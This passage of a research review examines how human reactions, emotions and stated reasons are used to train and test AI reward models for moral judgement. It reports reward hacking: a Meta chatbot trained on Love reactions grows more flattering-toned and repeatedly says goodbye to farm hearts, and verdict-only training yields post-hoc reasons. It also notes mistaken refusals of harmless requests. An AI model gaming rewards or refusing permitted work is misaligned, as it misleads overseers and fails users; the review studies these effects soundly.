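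Some replies also draw reactions more readily than others. Users may copy a useful factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Suppose 50% of users like a warm goodbye, and 4 in 1,000 of those send a heart. Suppose also that 90% like a correct answer about a medicine, but only 1 in 1,000 of those send one. The goodbye receives hearts from 0.20% of users and the medical answer from 0.09%. A reward model that treats silence as dislike would score the goodbye more than twice as high, although far more users liked the medical answer.

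The proposed remedy is to estimate the chance that a user likes each reply and the chance that a user acts, and to divide the silent cases among the possible explanations. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because click rates depend only on the product of the two chances, and 0.2% could be 50% × 0.4% or 10% × 2%. Separating them requires something more, such as an assumption about which replies people tend to act on, or a survey of users who stayed silent. The researchers tested the method on clicks simulated from datasets with explicit labels, so it remains uncertain how well it would work when real users stay silent.

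### Meta's Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a commercial chatbot on a reaction button. Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose it partly because it was associated with people coming back. If the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. (Keen users may simply send more hearts.)

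The reward model learned from one million examples. The reply had received a heart in 100,000 of them, a share deliberately set above the natural rate. The rest counted as negatives, so the training data did not distinguish users who were content but didn't react from users who disliked the reply. The model took up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimated the probability that the latest reply would get a heart.

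The reward model predicted hearts very well. The researchers took ten versions of the chatbot, none of them directly trained to attract hearts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the live reaction rate. The reward model also scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. But both figures only measure how well the model predicts hearts, so they would be just as high if people sent hearts mainly to replies that flattered them.

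Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot against a weighted combination of reward models. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on Love varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
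| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 37 extra hearts for this version and 1 to 19 for the one with the lower weight. They calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person may send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. A stricter calculation would probably still show an increase for this version, but it might not for the one with the lower weight.

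The paper describes the loss of helpfulness at the highest weight as 16%. This percentage doesn't mean much, because the helpfulness scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, where the zero point is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it means an annotator would prefer the reply from the version without Love training about 56% of the time, so the loss is real but modest. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point at either weight.

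The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The chatbot trained with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is over-optimisation, but the goodbyes can also be seen as misattribution, because the user was probably grateful for the whole conversation and the reward model credited its last message.

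Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that already score high on helpfulness, but leave this to future work. They also recommend screening new versions of a chatbot with the Love score only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

### Why a good refusal gets no hearts

The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Suppose a man asks the assistant to write a message that will frighten his former partner into giving up custody of their child. The assistant should refuse, and he will probably be annoyed. His former partner benefits from the refusal, but she can't send a heart because she isn't in the conversation, and he has no reason to send one.

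Users don't give a heart to a refusal that protects someone, or to a mistaken one, such as a refusal to explain how to store bleach safely. The signal can't distinguish between the two, while a reply that complies has at least some chance of pleasing the user. More data would not solve this. Even if every user reacted to every message, a user would still dislike a refusal that protected someone else, and the data would not include that other person's view.

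The researchers tried to remove misleading examples with a safety classifier, but this made only a marginal difference. They ended up relying on the separate safety reward model, trained on expert annotations, to counteract the bias by adding the concern for other people that was missing from the hearts. Emotional reactions from people outside the conversation might also reflect some of that concern. An annotator who read the custody request, for example, could well be angry on the woman's behalf. But hearts from users measure how the user feels, and in many moral cases the user is the person who needs to be told no.

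### Training on brain scans

Love reactions mostly reflect an assistant's manner, and the facial-feedback studies concerned games and errands. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho et al., 2024) came closer to moral judgement by training language models on brain activity. It used existing fMRI scans of people who had read about harmful or impure acts, some intentional and some accidental, and rated how wrong each one was. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in the blood supply, which lag a few seconds behind it.

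The researchers fine-tuned four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text of each scenario, to answer the commonsense questions in ETHICS, or to do both. They measured brain similarity by predicting brain activity from a model's internal representations and correlating the prediction with held-out scans. The largest model's correlation was 0.271 before fine-tuning, 0.266 after training on ETHICS alone and 0.273 after training on ETHICS and the scans together. Another model fell from 0.173 to 0.156 after the combined training. None of the models improved significantly. They also matched activity in the regions of interest, such as those for moral reasoning, no better than activity in the visual regions included as a control.

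Accuracy on ETHICS didn't consistently improve either. With the scans added, one model's average rose from 59.2% to 62.0% and another's fell from 64.1% to 52.9%, but results varied so much between runs that neither change is strong evidence that the scans helped or hurt.

A larger experiment might succeed where this one failed. The models had between 108 million and 864 million parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the researchers call for more data on moral reasoning. They also cite earlier work in which training vision models on recordings from macaque brains made the models behave more like people, which gives some reason to think the general idea could work.

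A success would still be hard to interpret. A brain scan taken while someone reads about a poisoning reflects any horror they feel, but also reading, imagining and working out what the poisoner knew. A model could get better at predicting such scans without learning anything from the horror.

### Emotional words and AI graders

Emotion may affect the scores when developers use a language model as the judge, even if they don't record anyone's feelings. Saim and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* with 4,678 contested moral situations from Social Chemistry, such as cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet. A language model rewrote each description twice, once with an added positive emotion ("Feeling relief, I...") and once with an added negative emotion ("Feeling sadness, I..."). Seven language models then rated how acceptable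 the conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7.

Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative emotions mostly lowered them, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. In the most sensitive, a version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters, positive emotions changed ratings by an average of +1.21 points and negative emotions by −1.15. For GPT-5.1, the averages were +0.12 and −0.24. In a second test, the researchers used sets of nearly identical claims from ETHICS. For instance, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. In up to 20% of sets, adding the same emotion to all the claims led a model to rate the unreasonable ones above the reasonable ones. For GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 3% or 4% of sets.

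Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations in all three versions. The average rating was 3.82 for the original wording, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, so negative emotions didn't lower it. They conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts. Four annotators are too few to establish this, particularly since negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. Each person also rated every version of a situation, so they may have noticed that the conduct was the same and tried to be consistent.

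Some of the shifts in the models' ratings may not have been errors. The emotions in these descriptions are those of the person who acted, not the anger or disgust of someone judging the act. Remorse raised the models' ratings, and many people would agree that someone who regrets an act deserves a milder judgement. Some descriptions used the form "Out of anger, I...", which gives a motive, and motives are often morally relevant. It is harder to defend a higher rating for buying a pedigree puppy just because the buyer felt joy.

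Emotional words are easy to add, and they could sway an AI grader. A user who says that the nurse lied "out of compassion" might get a kinder assessment than one who leaves the phrase out, even if both describe the same nurse. If the grader's scores then train an assistant, and the grader responds to emotional language in replies as it does in stories, the assistant could learn to add expressions of compassion or remorse whenever it excuses something. The study didn't test this, since its models rated situations, not replies. A developer could check by having the grader score matched replies with and without the emotional words, but would still have to decide which differences in score are justified.

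A developer might also tell the grader to react as an emotional reader would. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) induced emotions in language models, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. In a small version of Qwen, disgust led to harsher moral condemnation and anger led to more severe punishments. Emotional prompts often had exaggerated effects in the study's other tasks. For example, the model refused every gamble after a prompt describing mild fear.

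The disgust result agrees with the early experiments on people, but Landy and Goodwin's pooled estimate of the effect in people was close to zero. The model may have learned from its training text how disgust is supposed to affect judgement, so that its output fits that theory more closely than people's judgements do. If so, a developer who asks an AI grader for a disgusted reader's verdict will get one based on a popular belief about disgust, which may be a poor guide to how disgusted readers judge.

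## Whether people's stated reasons explain their verdicts

Unlike a frown or a vote for reply A, a written reason reveals what is wrong with the nurse's lie. For example, an annotator might write that the dying man could spend his last hours waiting for a second call from his son. A developer can dispute that reason or apply it to other cases, which she can't do with a frown.

The sentence may describe the cause of the verdict, in which case the annotator would have judged the lie less harshly if she hadn't thought of the second call. It may be an explanation she put together afterwards because the form asked for one. Or it may support the verdict, meaning that it counts against the lie no matter who thought of it or when. In the same way, a blood test supports a diagnosis even if the doctor had already made up her mind from the colour of the patient's skin. More than one of these can be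 true at once.

A stated reason can support a verdict even if it isn't what led the person to that verdict. The usual objection to justifications is that people rationalise, reaching a verdict first and looking for reasons later. If they do, the reasons they give didn't cause their verdicts. But if someone says it's wrong to lie to a man because he has waited for hours, his wait may be a reason not to lie to him, however that person reached the verdict.

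When people rationalise, the fact that an annotator has a reason is weaker evidence that she is right, because someone who looks only for reasons that support her own side will usually find one. Suppose (these figures are invented) that people can find a plausible reason for 95% of their correct verdicts and 90% of their mistaken ones. Learning that an annotator has a reason then multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. To learn more, a developer has to look at what the reason is.

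### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence that verdicts don't depend on reasons comes from interviews that Björklund, Haidt and Murphy reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). Students at the University of Virginia heard about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Whenever a student gave a reason for condemning them, the interviewer pointed to the part of the story that seemed to rule that reason out.

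At first, 20% of the 31 students said the siblings' behaviour was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, when someone is puzzled but stubbornly keeps a verdict without reasons to support it. Haidt told the magazine The Believer that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes. The study was very influential, but *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) points out that it had never been peer reviewed and that nobody had tried to replicate it directly.

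In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that the students did have reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. These students accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (average 83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nothing bad would follow for them or those close to them (20).

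Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. The interviewer argued that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons students picked from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. Yet at the end of the interview, all 21 said they couldn't believe the siblings' act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out this conflict to 17 of them, and all 17 admitted they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

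In the last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly had no reason for their verdict. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester, and 14 accepted both that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one withdrew her verdict, one withdrew the principle, and one said he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

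These studies show that most people who condemn the siblings can give reasons, but not that those reasons caused the verdict. Someone who already thinks an act is wrong may infer that it must do harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen.

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues illustrate this objection with a man who turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, he replies, "Yeah exactly!" He endorses the crowd as a reason, although it played no part in his decision. The researchers therefore counted participants as having a reason only if they had written it down without a prompt as well as endorsing it.

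In the largest of the three online studies, 502 people read about Julie and Mark and then read counterarguments. They could answer that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong, that what they did was wrong and the participant could give a reason, or that it was wrong but the participant couldn't think of a reason. The table shows how the rate of the last answer depends on which participants the researchers counted as having a reason and excluded.

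| People excluded | People left | Could not think of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (17.5%) |
| Those who endorsed a principle about harm or norms | 84 | 9 (10.7%) |
| Those who endorsed such a principle and had also written it down | 294 | 52 (17.7%) |
| As above, but harm counted only if they also applied it to boxing and other risky activities | 345 | 69 (20.0%) |

The principles people endorse are a poor guide to the ones they use. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 66 had endorsed a principle that would condemn it. But the boxing test seems too strict, since a person can consistently let boxers hit each other and still object to risking a family's happiness. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

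Dumbfounding seems to be real but much less common than the first study suggested. Of the 377 people who still condemned the siblings, 289 (77%) said they could give a reason.

Both sides ask people about their reasons without changing those reasons, so neither side's method can establish what caused a verdict. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, came closer by drawing people's attention to harm that could have occurred. This made their judgements of wrongness more severe, so at least some of them were responding to a reason.

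### Principles people follow but can't state

Some people who can't give a reason for their verdict may still be following a principle. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested this with pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect, so that a principle could be inferred from people's verdicts whether or not they mentioned it. The researchers then asked people to justify why they had judged the two cases differently.

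One study tested three principles. The first is that harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act, and the second is that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. The third is that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a side effect. For example, dropping a man through a trapdoor so that his body stops a trolley uses him as a means, while diverting the trolley onto a track where he happens to be standing harms him as a side effect. People's verdicts followed all three principles, but when they explained their verdicts, they generally appealed only to the first two.

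Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, write that a central motivation for intuitionist theories is people's inability to give a rational basis for many of their strong convictions. But people can have a principle without being able to state it. The distinction between means and side effects has a long history in moral philosophy, and many philosophers would defend it. The people in the 2006 study seem to have responded to this distinction, which may well support their verdicts, without being able to state it.

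Verdicts can therefore contain moral information that the accompanying reasons leave out. A reward model trained only on annotators' stated reasons might learn that pushing someone is worse than pulling a lever, and miss the difference between using a person and failing to spare him. But stating a principle can also help an annotator notice that physical contact swayed her and ask whether it should have.

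### Defending answers they never gave

People can also give reasons for verdicts they never reached. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey about moral principles and about dilemmas then in the news. They used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers, then recorded whether people would endorse and argue for the opposite of what they had just said.

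Hall and colleagues report that 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. They also report that most of the reversals went unnoticed, which implies that at least 31% of participants missed both. People often argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of their original position.

Researchers first found this effect, called choice blindness, in judgements of attractiveness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes an experiment in which people chose which of two faces they found more attractive on 15 trials. On three trials, a card trick left them holding the photo of the face they had rejected. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

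Reasons like these can't have caused the original choice. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence of rationalisation than dumbfounding, where researchers have to guess what the participants privately believed. But it shows only that people can invent reasons without noticing, not how often they do so when nobody has tampered with their answers. The participants may also have had weak views about some of the statements, or known good arguments on both sides.

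The arguments may still have been good. A student can make a sound point in a debate even if she was assigned her side or has forgotten which side she was on.

The result matters more to a developer who wants to use justifications to catch wrong labels. In the Nvidia dataset described earlier, annotators chose the better reply and then explained why. If an annotator clicks on B by mistake and the form asks her why B is better, she may well write a convincing paragraph in its favour. The developer would see an explanation that agrees with the label, and would trust the wrong label more.

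The mistake might even change the annotator's mind. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that, within seconds of choosing, people sometimes come to prefer the option the experimenter swapped in. One precaution is to ask for the annotator's reasons before she chooses. Another is to hide her choice when asking for her reasons, then check which reply those reasons favour.

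### The weights people say they use

An annotator may know which facts she considered and still be wrong about how much each one counted. In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues compared participants' own accounts of their decisions with the weights inferred from each person's choices. At the end of the fifth session, participants scored each of the eight facts about the patients from −3 (strongly against giving that patient the kidney) to 3 (strongly in favour). They also ranked the facts by influence and could describe their strategy in words.

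The self-reported scores were furthest from the inferred weights in the two groups that answered repeated questions most consistently. These people based their choices on very few facts but said that more facts mattered. People who were less consistent used many facts and reported using many, so their scores fitted better. The difference between groups was borderline significant for the scores (p = 0.05) and not significant for the rankings (p = 0.65) or the written strategies (p = 0.25). Even so, an annotator who gives consistent verdicts may not be good at explaining them.

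Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire. Suppose a participant's choices imply that life expectancy has 80% of the weight and four other facts have 5% each. The scale only allows whole numbers, and the largest difference she can report is a 3 for life expectancy and a 1 for each of the others. Life expectancy then gets 3/7 of the total, or 43%, so she appears to have misreported her weights even though she couldn't have reported them accurately on this scale.

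People can also be right that a factor matters to them even when a statistical model fitted to their choices gives it little weight. For example, someone might consider how many children each patient has only when both patients would gain the same number of years. Such ties would be uncommon in randomly generated pairs, so the model would give children almost no weight.

The developer might prefer to follow a participant's stated reasons even if they don't explain her choices. She may sincerely believe that children should count, but have neglected them because they were in the eighth fact on the screen, which was hard to keep in mind. Whether the developer should use her principles to correct her choices, or the reverse, depends on why the developer asked her.

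### Whether thinking changes the verdict

If people's reasons were only explanations after the fact, thinking harder about a case shouldn't change their verdicts. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to show that it does. Some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, before judging moral dilemmas. Doing the puzzles first made people more willing to accept harm for the sake of a better overall result.

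FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate this finding, both of which failed. In one, people who saw the puzzles first were no more inclined to favour the better overall result. Experiments that used time pressure or a distracting task to interfere with reflection have also been difficult to replicate.

However, the puzzles were only meant to put people in a reflective mood, so these failures are only weak evidence about whether particular reasons change verdicts. Paxton and colleagues' second experiment was more relevant. People read about incest between consenting adult siblings, with either a strong or a weak argument in its defence. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when people had extra time to think. If this result is reliable, rationalisation alone can't easily explain it, because a person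 who only wants to defend her first reaction has no reason to be swayed by a better argument against it. Given the failures with the first experiment, though, it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result.

The dumbfounding studies give a rough idea of how often arguments change people's verdicts. In McHugh and colleagues' largest study, 379 people rated the siblings' behaviour as wrong before reading the counterarguments. Afterwards, 22 were neutral and five approved, so about 7% stopped condemning it. The rate is low, but if most people privately believed that the siblings would come to harm, an argument that assumed otherwise gave them little reason to change their minds.

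Asking people to think about their reasons may also change which considerations they notice. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but their sensitivity to consequences didn't change. Puzzle-based reflection was expected to push people towards consequences, so more reflection evidently doesn't have one predictable effect on moral judgement.

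If the result is right, adding a box for reasons to an annotation form may change the verdicts. In the nurse case, annotators who have to explain themselves might put more weight on the rule against lying, which could turn a three-to-two vote into four to one. Verdicts collected with and without such a box may not be comparable, so developers should check whether they differ before pooling them.

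### What justifications can still be used for

A developer who wants to know what caused a verdict should vary the case, as she might to test an emotion, rather than rely on the annotator's explanation. If other annotators condemn the lie less when the patient loses consciousness within minutes, the wait for a second call mattered to at least some people.

If verdicts did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because people often have more than one sufficient reason. An annotator who also believes that a dying man is owed the truth would condemn the lie in both versions. The same applies to the Julie and Mark case. The students in Royzman and colleagues' study began with about two listed reasons each, and someone who loses one good reason but keeps another has no need to change her verdict.

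Stated reasons are more useful for checking verdicts than for explaining them, but they mainly help find mistakes. An annotator who writes that the nurse lied to get the patient's money has misread the story, so the developer can set that label aside. A sensible reason is much weaker evidence that the annotator read the story correctly. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 10% of annotators misread a case and half of those reveal it in their reasons. Of every 95 annotators whose reasons look fine, 5 have still misread the case, so checking reasons lowers the share of misreadings only from 10% to about 5%.

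Developers should be especially careful about discarding verdicts given without a reason. People seem to need a reason for condemning an act, but not for seeing nothing wrong with it. In McHugh and colleagues' largest study, dropping the 88 people who couldn't think of a reason would raise the share who saw nothing wrong from 25% to 30%. Dropping such verdicts could also exclude people who follow a principle they can't state, such as the one about means and side effects.

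The objection about rationalising matters least when the reasons themselves are what the model should learn. If a user asks whether the nurse did wrong, a good answer should mention the second call, the patient's wishes and the comfort the lie gave him. These reasons need only bear on the question, whether or not they caused an annotator's verdict. The developer could even ask annotators to argue for the verdict they reject, since Hall and colleagues' participants did this well without meaning to.

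She would still need someone to judge which arguments are good, because it is evidently easy to argue coherently for either side. The kidney study also gives her reason to be wary of the weights people attach to their reasons. An annotator may be right that honesty and comfort both matter in the nurse case but misjudge how much of one she herself would give up for the other.

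## Training and testing reward models on reasons

A developer can pair an annotator's written reason, such as the one about the second call, with the annotator's choice of reply, and train a reward model to write similar reasons before it gives a verdict. She can also reward the model when its reasons match the annotator's. Or she can leave annotators out, have an AI judge grade how well an assistant reasons about the nurse, and train the assistant on the grades.

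The hope is that a reward model that scores replies for the right reasons will do better on new cases. A model that scores reply A higher because A mentions the second call should give that point less weight in a new case where the patient has lost consciousness, while a model that scores A higher because A sounds indignant will still favor it.

### Writing the reason before the verdict

Most reward models return only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that compares two replies in writing and then names the better one. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset is well suited to testing this design because its annotators explained their choices. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write such an explanation before choosing the better reply, and trained another copy of the same starting model to give only the choice.

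On RewardBench, the model that learned only verdicts was right 90.0% of the time, and the one that also learned the explanations was right 88.1% of the time. Both did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model described earlier, which scored 91.5%. The explanations helped in the category that tests whether a model can tell a great reply from a good one (82.2% compared with 80.0%). They hurt most in mathematics and coding, where accuracy fell from 90.9% to 84.9%. The researchers suggest that people's reasons for preferring one everyday reply to another may not carry over to specialised subjects. They also caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that the annotators wrote their explanations in whatever form they liked. Training on up to three people's explanations of each task worked better than training on one person's (88.1% compared with 86.1%).

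Generative reward models have since improved, and many developers now train them by reinforcement learning. The model can write any reasoning and receives a reward if its verdict matches the human one. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several generative models on RM-Bench, a test in which differences in style can mislead a judge. Most score between 81% and 86%, while two ordinary reward models score about 70%. On the safety questions, though, the ordinary models do about as well as the best generative ones. The models also differ in size and training data, so writing reasons may not explain the whole gap on the other questions.

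### Matching reasons one by one

A generative reward model rewarded only for picking the right reply can give any reasons for its choice. Wang and colleagues, many of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, therefore measured how well a model's reasons match a person's. They took 250 examples from each of four domains in HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset with expert explanations. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points that cited concrete evidence, and to drop repetitions and general remarks. They checked 93 of the results by hand and kept examples with three to seven points.

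Each model under test chose a reply and listed five reasons. Another language model scored how well each reason matched each human point, from 0 to 1. The researchers then paired reasons with points to make the total score S as high as possible, using each reason and each point at most once. With n human points, the example scores

S / n,

and the average over all examples is the model's rationale consistency. Using each reason only once stops a model from covering several points with one broad remark. "The lie was disrespectful" could otherwise count as a match for separate points about truth, consent and false hope.

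In one example, a user asks for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert prefers reply B, noting that A omits the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both choose B. The reasons o3 gives match three of the expert's four points. The reasons o3-mini gives match none, and one is that B labels its advertisements as under 100 characters, which is not the same as checking their length.

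Among the 19 models tested, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash differed from Gemini 3 Pro in the same way. The scores hardly changed when a different language model did the matching. The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing examples with other annotators (correlation of 0.85).

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Other researchers usually use that term for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The wrong reasons from o3-mini look more like unchecked mistakes, and nothing in these results suggests pretence.

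Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. The scoring limits this figure, because a list of five reasons can match at most five of seven points, or 71%, and a good reason that the expert overlooked gets no credit. The comparison doesn't include a second human expert, so it is unclear how well a person would have done.

The step that drops general remarks could remove important reasons in moral cases. "He was owed the truth" cites no particular passage in either reply, but it may be the annotator's main reason for preferring A.

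### Whether training on human reasons helps

The same researchers then used the matches as a reward. A model received no reward if its verdict was wrong. If the verdict was right, the reward depended on how many human points the model recovered and how near the top of its list of reasons they appeared. For each matching reason, the researchers calculated the share of matches among the reasons from the top of the list through that one. They then added these shares and divided the total by the number of human points.

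Suppose there are four human points and the model matches three of them with the first, third and fifth reasons on its list. It earns

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 4 ≈ 0.57.

If the three matches were in the last three places, it would earn only 0.36. This scoring rewards the model for putting the reasons that mattered to the human expert ahead of weak ones.

They compared this with training that rewarded only the verdict. The first two rows of the table are for the larger of the two models they trained. JudgeBench tests models on difficult factual and logical comparisons.

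| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | not reported | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | not reported | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one reply without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

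Rewarding only the verdict made the model's reasons worse. It increasingly praised the winning reply without comparing the replies, as one would expect if it reached a verdict first and then produced reasons to support it. Rewarding the reasons reversed this and made the verdicts more accurate. An assistant trained against the resulting reward model scored 69.1% on a standard creative writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained against the verdict-only version.

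Much of this may not carry over to moral judgement. On creative writing, rationale consistency was only 1.4 points higher than before any training. On RM-Bench's safety questions, which come closest to moral ones, the larger model scored 93.6% with either reward. The gains were largest on tasks with something to check, such as whether a program works. In the nurse case, a reward model could check whether reply B mentions that the son never called, but it couldn't check in the same way whether the man's comfort outweighed his claim to the truth.

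### Same verdicts, different principles

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the reasons people and language models give for their moral judgments. They chose 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, 100 from each of its five parts, excluding any that a reader could settle by common knowledge or the wording alone. Three people from a pool of five judged each item and gave reasons, and seven language models did the same with matching instructions.

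For the commonsense items, anyone who judged an action wrong could tick several reasons from a list of ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. In the duty items, someone offers an excuse for not doing what was asked, and the judges also said what was wrong with the excuse, for instance that it was irrelevant or morally wrong. For the justice items, the judges picked a single reason, such as that a person deserved the treatment. For the remaining two parts, the researchers collected reasons as free text, which they have not yet analysed.

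Three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of items. The four smaller open models matched it on 79% to 86%.

The researchers measured rationale agreement, or how far two judges cite the same reasons, by dividing the number of principles both judges ticked by the number that at least one ticked. If one judge ticks harm and truth and another ticks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. Where judges could pick only one reason, the researchers counted how often two judges picked the same one.

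| Reasons compared | Humans with humans | Frontier models with each other | Humans with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duty items | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason, justice items | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

An overlap of 0.42 is higher than it may seem, because if two judges tick equally many principles, each cites about 59% of the principles the other does. An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to 52%, and 0.69 to 81%. Overlap also falls when one judge ticks more principles than another, even if both have the same main reason in mind.

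Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreeing with people's verdicts isn't the same as sharing their moral grounds. This is true, but it also applies between people. Two human annotators gave the same verdict 88% of the time, but their overlap on commonsense principles was only 0.42. In every row of the table, the human-model figure is 83% to 89% of the human-human figure. A model's reasons are therefore only a little further from a person's than another person's reasons are, so treating low overlap as proof that a model is misaligned would mean saying nearly the same of human annotators.

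The researchers say low overlap isn't a failure of annotation, because a harmful act may also be dishonest and disrespectful. They put more weight on the overall mix of reasons, where people and models differ in a consistent direction. For the duty items, people most often called a bad excuse irrelevant (38% of their answers), while frontier models called it morally wrong 57% of the time. People cited keeping promises more than any other principle in these items (27%), and the models cited it far less. For commonsense items, harm was the most common reason for both, but respect made up 26% of the frontier models' reasons and 18% of people's.

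Ordinary disagreement between people wouldn't produce such a shift if the annotators were a fair sample. But there were only five, all from a broadly Central European background, and each supplied about 300 sets of answers on average, so one person who often ticked "irrelevant" could have changed the mix noticeably. The mix also includes items on which the verdicts differed, although these were only about one in nine with frontier models.

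Some of the differences don't seem to be model errors. In one item, someone says she doesn't have to pay at a toll booth because she stole the car. Two of three people labeled the excuse irrelevant and every model labeled it morally wrong, and both labels seem fair. In another, someone says he doesn't need to walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. Several models labeled this excuse morally wrong too, which does seem to be a mistake, since the only problem is that yesterday's walk doesn't count for today.

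Differences like this could matter in new cases. A reward model that treats lying mainly as a lack of respect may score a very courteous lie, such as the nurse's, too highly. A model that treats lying as a breach of trust would probably penalize the nurse's lie however gently she spoke.

The best-supported result is that the frontier models agree closely with each other. A developer therefore learns less when three of them give the same reason for condemning the nurse than when three people do. An AI judge might also approve of another AI's reasons partly because both favour the same few principles.

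The results are also a reason to collect a human baseline for the 40% in the Alibaba study. If people often cite different reasons for the same verdict, a model can score well below 100% and still reason much as another person would. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, since one uses a fixed list of principles and the other uses free text about ordinary tasks.

### Rewarding an assistant for moral reasoning

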